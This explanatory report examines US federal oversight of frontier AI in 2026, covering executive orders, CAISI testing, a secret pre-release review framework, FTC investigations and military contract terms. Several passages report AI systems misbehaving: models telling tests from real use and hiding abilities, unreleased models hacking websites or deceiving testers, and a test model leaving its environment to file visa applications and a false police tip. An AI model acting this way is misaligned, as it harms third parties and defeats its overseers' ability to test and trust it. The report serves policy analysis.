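# Is US regulation of frontier AI adequate, and how does federal policy shape what developers release?

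## What are frontier systems, and what powers does Washington have over them?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies, most of them American, train these models. No federal statute sets safety duties for those companies. Presidents have relied instead on executive orders, voluntary testing, export controls and the government's purchasing power, while some states have passed their own laws and Congress has argued over whether to override them. Judging whether this is enough requires some understanding of the models and of what each kind of legal instrument can make a company do.

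### The models and the companies that train them

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes frontier AI as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), a critique from a left-leaning think tank, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

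Developers make a model by training a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. This pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the weights has the model, so "release" can mean either keeping the weights and selling access over the internet, or publishing them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

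A company can also use a model internally before release, or without ever releasing it. Outsiders know little about this practice, called internal deployment. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover a model that the developer's own engineers already use every day. California's legislators faced this problem when they wrote Senate Bill 53, the state's frontier AI law of September 2025. The act, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits "deploy" to making a model available to a third party, so the drafters had to add separate provisions on internal use.

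Developers set out most of what they do about severe risks in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Companies typically make conditional promises, such as adding certain safeguards before release if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that possibility. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework that year. Each company generally chooses its own thresholds.

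### Why laws count computation

A law on frontier models has to specify which models it covers, and "the most capable" is too vague for a statute. The usual substitute is a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, during training. President Joe Biden used that figure in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and California's legislators used it again in 2025. Biden's order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at its maximum would reach the training threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because chips achieve only part of their theoretical maximum.

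Computation is used as the proxy partly because, for most of the past decade, AI models improved largely through being trained with more of it. A numerical threshold is also practical. California's legislators told a state agency to review the definition every year, considering whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, whether the determination is simple, and whether someone other than the developer can verify it. Computation meets these criteria fairly well. A company plans and pays for its chips in advance, whereas a test score exists only once there is a model to test. The threshold also spares small firms, few of which could afford such a training run.

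But the link between computation and capability is weakening. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before answering. California's threshold counts computation used in post-training but not computation used when the model runs. A smaller model can also learn from a stronger model's outputs, a process called distillation. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, so a distilled model can gain much of a frontier model's ability with a tiny fraction of the computation.

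Biden set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where a fairly small model might be dangerous. In June 2026 President Donald Trump dropped computation as a criterion. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a "covered frontier model" by its score on a classified test of cyber capabilities. Such a test measures one danger directly, but outsiders cannot check the result.

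### What could go wrong

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three kinds. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and making biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs and people's declining ability to think for themselves, come from widespread use.

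The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. Criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI in their operations in 2025, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, though more models had begun to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. Their evidence stops in December 2025, and their judgment may be out of date. In 2026 the Center for American Progress cited numerous newly disclosed cases of "rogue model hacking".

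Each kind of risk calls for different rules. A check before release can catch a model that would help an attacker, but a malfunction can happen inside the company before any such check. No single release causes mass unemployment, so rules that assess models one by one will largely miss systemic effects. All of these risks also pose what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench useless rules, and one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. Much of the American argument over AI regulation is about which mistake would be worse.

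### What each legal instrument can compel

Only Congress can create a new general duty for private companies at the federal level. It could pass a statute requiring every frontier developer to test its models before release, setting fines for those that do not, and giving an agency the staff and authority to enforce the requirement. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

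Agency rules also bind companies, but an agency needs authority from a statute to issue one and must follow the procedures Congress has set. Courts can set aside a rule that exceeds that authority. Congress has not given any agency a mandate over the safety of frontier models, so agencies rely on older powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to officials who work for the President. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a legal primer for Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. Neither source gives the President general authority to regulate private business. In the leading case, *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's 1952 order to seize the steel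 industry (National Constitution Center, *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*). Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson proposed there: a President is strongest when acting with Congress's authorisation, on uncertain ground when Congress has been silent, and weakest when acting against its will. An order telling AI companies to hold back their models, without a statute authorising it, would at best fall into the uncertain middle category.

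The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, gives an example from the 1940s. Several plaintiffs sued under a 1942 order that promised extra wages to war workers who had to work seven days in a row. Federal courts dismissed the suits for lack of jurisdiction because Congress had not authorised the order, so it was not a law.

Biden's order reached private companies through statutes passed by Congress. Without them, it would only have been an instruction to the Commerce Department. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make demands of industry for national defence. For separate rules on cloud computing, he invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

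The government can also attach conditions to what it buys. It can refuse a product without a new law, but its conditions bind only companies that want the contract. Rejecting those conditions may be expensive for a developer. After a dispute over contract terms, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and defended the designation in court.

Finally, a court judgment binds the parties to a case. A judge can order a company to pay damages or stop doing something, and can forbid officials to enforce an unlawful order. People who object to an executive order usually sue the officials who carry it out. Judges have to wait for someone to sue and then apply existing law, so they cannot draw up a testing regime in advance.

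Besides regulating companies, the federal government can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal floor sets a national minimum and lets states demand more. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the Clean Water Act's pollution standards as an example. A federal ceiling forbids states to demand more than the federal standard. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, trace the doctrine to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. They distinguish express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation states that it overrides state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer this from the federal law's structure and purpose. Without a federal statute on frontier AI, courts have little basis for inferring preemption, so opponents of state AI laws have kept going back to Congress.

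### From the Biden order to the 2026 elections

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Companies developing models above the threshold had to tell the government their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The order's definition of a dangerous model included those that could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automate hacking, or evade human control through deception. The order gave no official the power to stop a release.

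Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He didn't need a vote in Congress, because a President can generally revoke a predecessor's orders. He then issued his own order to remove "barriers" to AI development.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its some thirty sections made recommendations to federal agencies but created no duties for developers. Hours after its release, Frazier, Egan and colleagues (2025) described it on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, as a programme of deregulation that also included support for open models, better government evaluation of AI and research into how models work. Under the plan, agencies would consider a state's AI rules when deciding on some federal funding, and would buy only models that met a standard of objectivity. Neil Chilson, a guest who favours light regulation, found the funding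 passage too weak. Tim Fist, another guest, doubted that anyone could reliably train a model to meet such a standard, and warned that recommendations without a named agency and a deadline would probably have no effect.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress replace those laws with a single national framework. The mood changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had exposed tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities, many of them decades old, according to Urwin (2026) in *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The company limited access to selected partners, and members of Congress wrote to Trump urging him to deal with the security threat.

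Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, setting up a voluntary review of models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as a shift from AI safety to AI security. The change in scope supports this reading, since Biden's definition covered weapons and loss of human control as well as hacking, while the new order's test for a covered model considers only cyber capabilities. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had to withdraw them from public use.

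Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will control them from January 2027. Trump can still veto bills, so a frontier AI statute will need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

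## What does federal law require of a frontier developer today?

No federal law requires a developer to announce that it is training a frontier model, test the model for dangerous capabilities or ask permission to release it. General laws on deception, hacking and government contracts apply, but mostly after something has gone wrong. Before then, much of what the federal government asks of developers is voluntary.

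### Training, testing and internal use

Under Biden's executive order, an American company starting its largest training run yet would have had to tell the Commerce Department. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 to put such reports on a regular schedule, but Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule. Executive Order 14409 did not restore this requirement. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks in that order, all assigned to federal agencies.

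Stealing the company's model weights would be a crime, but the company has no general federal duty to protect them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by Trump on 5 June, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. Officials may share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, run joint red-team exercises and help companies stop rivals from distilling their models. A company that declines goes without this help but faces no penalty. Export controls can restrict who gets access to a model, but they don't set a security standard for the company's buildings and networks.

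Safety testing is also up to the developer. Executive Order 14409 invites companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners receive it, and explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a legal critique of the order, courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory review that no statute authorized.

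Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Ruiz, in *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"*, describes four layers of safety checks in it, including internal testing, an outside audit and a review by each company's board. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. On legislation, it suggests only that a law may make sense later.

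Meanwhile the company's engineers have probably begun using the model, and federal law doesn't require them to wait for tests or tell anyone. The government's 30 days come before the model goes to trusted partners, so internal use can begin well before any official sees it. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports several incidents in which unreleased models have already hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in testing.

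### Publishing results and reporting incidents

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to publish a safety report when it releases a model. Under federal law, the developer can publish all of its test results, a flattering selection or none. Some states do require disclosure, and reports published to comply with those laws are available to the whole country.

The administration has tried to impose stronger requirements for incidents. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. Officials had processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any of the department's systems. Philadelphia police also said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not discover the incidents until late September.

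The next day the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. (Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in official communications.) The leaders called the process "not optional". But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that they did not explain how they would enforce it or what penalty a company would face for not disclosing an incident. Their statement cites no statute. It also does not define "incident", so a developer could not tell from it whether a model's failed attempt to escape a test environment counts. The only agreement it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies.

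A court would probably not enforce a demand like that, but companies still have reasons to comply because the people making it hold other powers. One of the force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and another, Emil Michael, is a Pentagon undersecretary. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

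The Super Intelligence Force had not yet built a system for companies to report through. Michael was given that job, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

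### What consumer, securities and computer-crime law can reach

IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump, asked in September whether AI needed guardrails, spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and named the Justice Department and the FBI as institutions that could deal with wrongdoing. This is the usual argument for relying on existing law. Fraud and hacking are illegal whatever tools people use, and an old statute with an experienced enforcer can be more useful than a new one that lacks one. The strength of this argument depends on what the existing statutes cover.

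The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Neither definition mentions AI, but advertising safeguards that a developer doesn't have would easily count as deceptive.

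The agency has begun to use this power on frontier developers. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities. Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that the FTC plans to make top executives testify. The agency can ask a court to enforce the demands, so the companies have a legal duty to answer them. The FTC has not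 accused either company of breaking the law.

The ban on deceptive practices exposes developers that publish detailed safety frameworks to more scrutiny, because the FTC can check their conduct against dozens of promises. It has very little to check if a developer publishes nothing. The accord of September 2026 might add more promises, if the FTC could show that consumers relied on it. The FTC could use the ban on unfair practices against a company that published nothing, but it would have to show that consumers had been injured or were likely to be. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start an epidemic might not meet that standard, even if the epidemic would kill a great many people. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under either ban. It usually seeks an order, and can then fine the company for violating it.

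Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Companies listed on a stock exchange must regularly report the main risks to their business, and no company, listed or private, may lie about important facts when selling its shares. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. The same rules would apply to a developer that told investors it had run safety tests when it hadn't. But the rules cover only facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, and a danger that falls mainly on strangers may barely affect the share price. Here too, a developer takes less legal risk by saying nothing, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors cannot sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes something the company did say misleading.

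Computer-crime law applies both before and after release, so it is one of the few federal laws that can reach internal deployment. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the Justice Department to prioritize AI-related cases under three existing statutes, on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, the targets are people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use AI agents to obtain data for later crimes. The statutes work well against a criminal who directs a model at a bank, but much less well when a model leaves its test environment and breaks into other computers without being told to, because prosecutors generally have to prove that a person acted knowingly or with intent. If the engineers neither wanted nor expected the break-in, there may be no one to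 convict. The statutes also don't specify how carefully a company must contain a model that can hack.

### Conditions on federal contracts

A developer that sells to the government takes on further duties by contract. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". McDermott lists these as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Both concern the slant of a model's answers, so a model could satisfy them and still give accurate, neutral instructions for making a nerve agent.

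NSPM-11 covers AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use, and it grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and one supplier, Anthropic. Anthropic had insisted that its contract forbid the use of its AI in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes". According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), the supply-chain-risk designation followed when Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

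The memorandum directs officials to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which military personnel depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, officials must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and this extends to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

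The government has a good reason for the no-disable clause, since an army cannot rely on a tool that its supplier might switch off during a war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the clause settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what counts as a lawful use. The clause could also work against safety in some cases, because a developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model in military use might need official approval before making a major change to it.

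NSPM-11 calls for testing and requires the AI adopted by the agencies it covers to be reliable and controllable. These requirements protect the government as a customer, but they don't apply to a version that the same developer sells to the public.

### CAISI's testing agreements

Much of the government's direct knowledge of unreleased models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and took its present role in 2025. NIST has renamed the centre on its web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, to match Trump's preferred term, though news items there still use the old name.

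The institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gaining access to each company's major new models before and after public release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Neither set of agreements included Meta.

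Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing these versions matters because a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to, and someone who steals the weights or gets around the safeguards could get the answer. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified facilities. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

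CAISI is a small office for that much testing. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish the institute, a small fraction of what one leading model costs to build. CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its examples do not include loss of control, which the incidents of 2026 have made more pressing. The centre is also industry's main contact in government and is instructed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. Combining this role with testing may make it harder for the centre to publish bad news about an American model.

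The public sees little of the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, but the institute published reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 late that year. The assessment NIST now features on CAISI's page is of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that CAISI could test without an agreement because its developer, Z.ai, published the weights in June 2026.

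A developer breaks no law by declining to sign an agreement with CAISI, or by signing one and releasing a model despite a worrying test result. CAISI cannot demand a model, fine a company or delay a release. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 would also have gaps if major developers stayed out. But McDermott tells its clients that dealing with the government under that order could affect a developer's competitive position, and that the voluntary framework might evolve into a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable company. A developer that had skipped the tests its competitors accepted could then have trouble defending itself in a lawsuit.

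## How does the government review a model before release?

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the federal review of new frontier models in less than a page. Trump left most of the details to a separate "voluntary framework", which the White House finished in August 2026 and has kept secret. Outsiders have had to infer how the process works from the order, leaks, a lawsuit and a few model releases.

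### What the order sets up

The review begins with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop it and to decide how high a score makes a model a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn its model's results.

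A developer can ask for this decision while still developing a model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get the model before the public does. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The aim is largely defensive. A bank or a water company with early access could use the model to find and fix holes in its own software before criminals can use the same model to exploit them.

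The order's 30 days end when the partners receive the model, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before everyone else. A developer that follows the process could wait a month for officials and then several more weeks while its partners patch their systems.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only what officials do under Section 3. Another clause preserves the powers Congress has already given agencies, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used ten days later to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

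An earlier draft of the order was more demanding. Curi reported on 20 May that under this draft, developers would give officials access to a model at least 90 days before its public release, and would also give access to certain operators of critical infrastructure. Trump called off the signing on 21 May. Technology leaders had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's summary. The draft set a minimum of 90 days, whereas the final order sets a maximum of 30, so a developer could give the government access for a single day and still follow the order. But the draft's period ran until public release, and the final order's runs only until partners get access, so the public won't necessarily get a model sooner under the final order.

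### GPT-5.6, the first test

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a version of this process before the framework existed. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office had asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic.

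OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview to about 20 partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. OpenAI also objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default".

Fortune (2026) reports that the model stayed below "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack its own system and find weaknesses, and it planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. So the delay may have had some safety value, even though OpenAI hadn't wanted it. Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA's benchmark gave a more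 worrying result than OpenAI's tests, or whether the benchmark was ready.

OpenAI announced late on 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI released the model as scheduled, 13 days after the preview began.

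Section 3 of the order gives officials a part in choosing trusted partners, but no say over when a developer can go on to release the model to the general public. For GPT-5.6, officials appear to have gone beyond the order by deciding that timing too.

### The secret framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the official wouldn't say what the final text contained or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

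The next day, White House staff went over the framework with a larger group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms among those present. Staff did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, and Curi reports that the companies have essentially been relying on memory since.

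People briefed at those meetings described some of the framework's contents to Curi. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source said the government was in effect telling developers that they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

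This definition is hard to reconcile with the order, which makes coverage depend on a classified test of cyber capabilities. The loose definition may serve only to help developers decide which models to submit, while the NSA's test still determines which are covered. If the definition replaces the test, officials have much more discretion than the order suggests.

During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. They have encouraged companies to submit nearly final models instead of early versions. The framework also limits employees' access to the model during the 30 days. Fortune (2026) took this to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, taking part could be a burden for a company, because it would have to restrict its engineers' use of its best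 model for up to a month.

Much of what a developer would want to know remains unclear. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government has good reason to review models with advanced cyber capabilities, but argues that a legitimate process needs rules that people can read:

- **Thresholds.** A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training, whether its model will need a review. Export-control rules have worked this way for decades. They publish a simple trigger, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified.
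- **Time limits.** No published rule fixes when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. De Mooy wants developers to be free to release at that point unless the government invokes a specific legal power.
- **Early access.** About 100 organisations had access by August, and the government had not published any criteria for choosing them. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can qualify.
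- **Appeals.** There is no known way to contest a decision. De Mooy proposes a written explanation and an appeal to a different government authority.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to deadlines or appeals, because knowing how long the review lasts doesn't help a developer cheat on a cyber test.

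Keeping the framework secret also favours the companies that saw a preview of it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Some companies that work with open models told Fortune that customers might switch to closed models that looked "government-approved".

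### Attempts to obtain it

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the criteria for early access and the legal basis of the programme, but not for the classified thresholds. It also asks about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under the same order.

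The government's first response came quickly, in mid-September, but its 132 pages revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

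The government did have to provide an index of what it was withholding, and the index is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three kinds of record:

- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government gave this as its record on the legal basis for the programme.
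- Twenty-eight messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The messages show that officials began clearing partners the day before OpenAI's preview, more than a month before the date on the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. The government is withholding the partners' names because, it says, they come from confidential customer lists that the National Cyber Director's office received. This suggests that developers propose partners from their own customers and the government approves them, which would fit the order's promise that the two choose partners jointly. If so, organisations without a commercial relationship with a developer, such as small research groups, may have little chance of being considered.

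The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which protects classified information. That conflicts with the official's remark in August, unless the government has classified the document since. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early November.

### How later releases went

Forlini reports that Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July. The next major case was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical cyber threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

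OpenAI released Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, paying customers were to follow within days, and only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyber capabilities. This looks much like the GPT-5.6 release, but OpenAI itself had slowed Astra's launch to add safety testing. Outsiders can't easily tell a company's own caution from a government request.

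Anthropic also divides access by risk. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. On 9 November, Anthropic made Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, available to all users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2. It is not publicly known whether officials reviewed these models or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, or for how long. GPT-5.6 remains the only release with a detailed public account of the government's role.

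### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration has created de facto licensing, in which developers need the government's approval to release a model even though no law requires a licence. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the President decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets it. On this view, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and every other developer now faces the same implicit threat.

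In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner worries more about abuse. An administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the secrecy would make them hard to detect.

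*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the government's review programme a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day of OpenAI's limited preview. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed officials for dismissing the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts they needed.

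The administration says participation is voluntary. The order states this and disclaims any licensing requirement, and no statute penalises a company for staying out. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic seven weeks before the framework was complete, so the action can't have been punishment for declining to follow the framework. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

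That description doesn't help the administration's case much, because a developer has reason to stay in the good graces of a government that buys its products, investigates it and can restrict its exports. The clearest test would be a developer releasing a covered model without a review. If it faced no consequences, the programme would look voluntary. No developer is publicly known to have done this. In the best-documented case, GPT-5.6, the company changed its plans at the government's request and waited for approval. That is good evidence that the government's assent mattered in June and July, but weaker evidence of a permanent system covering every developer.

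Formal licensing would be better for developers in some ways. A licensing law would normally set criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. An informal request has none of these, and it is harder to challenge in court because no official has formally ordered the company to do anything. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and review by a judge.

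### What the review can miss

Developers can stay out of the review, and even one that cooperates fully may not get a thorough one. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the criteria for covered models might be too narrow and the review too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing funding and leaves unclear who should do the technical work. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats could also become a target for hackers.

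The order's criteria are narrow. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify under a purely cyber benchmark. The leaked definition, which mentions national security risks, might cover such a model, but a developer can't be sure.

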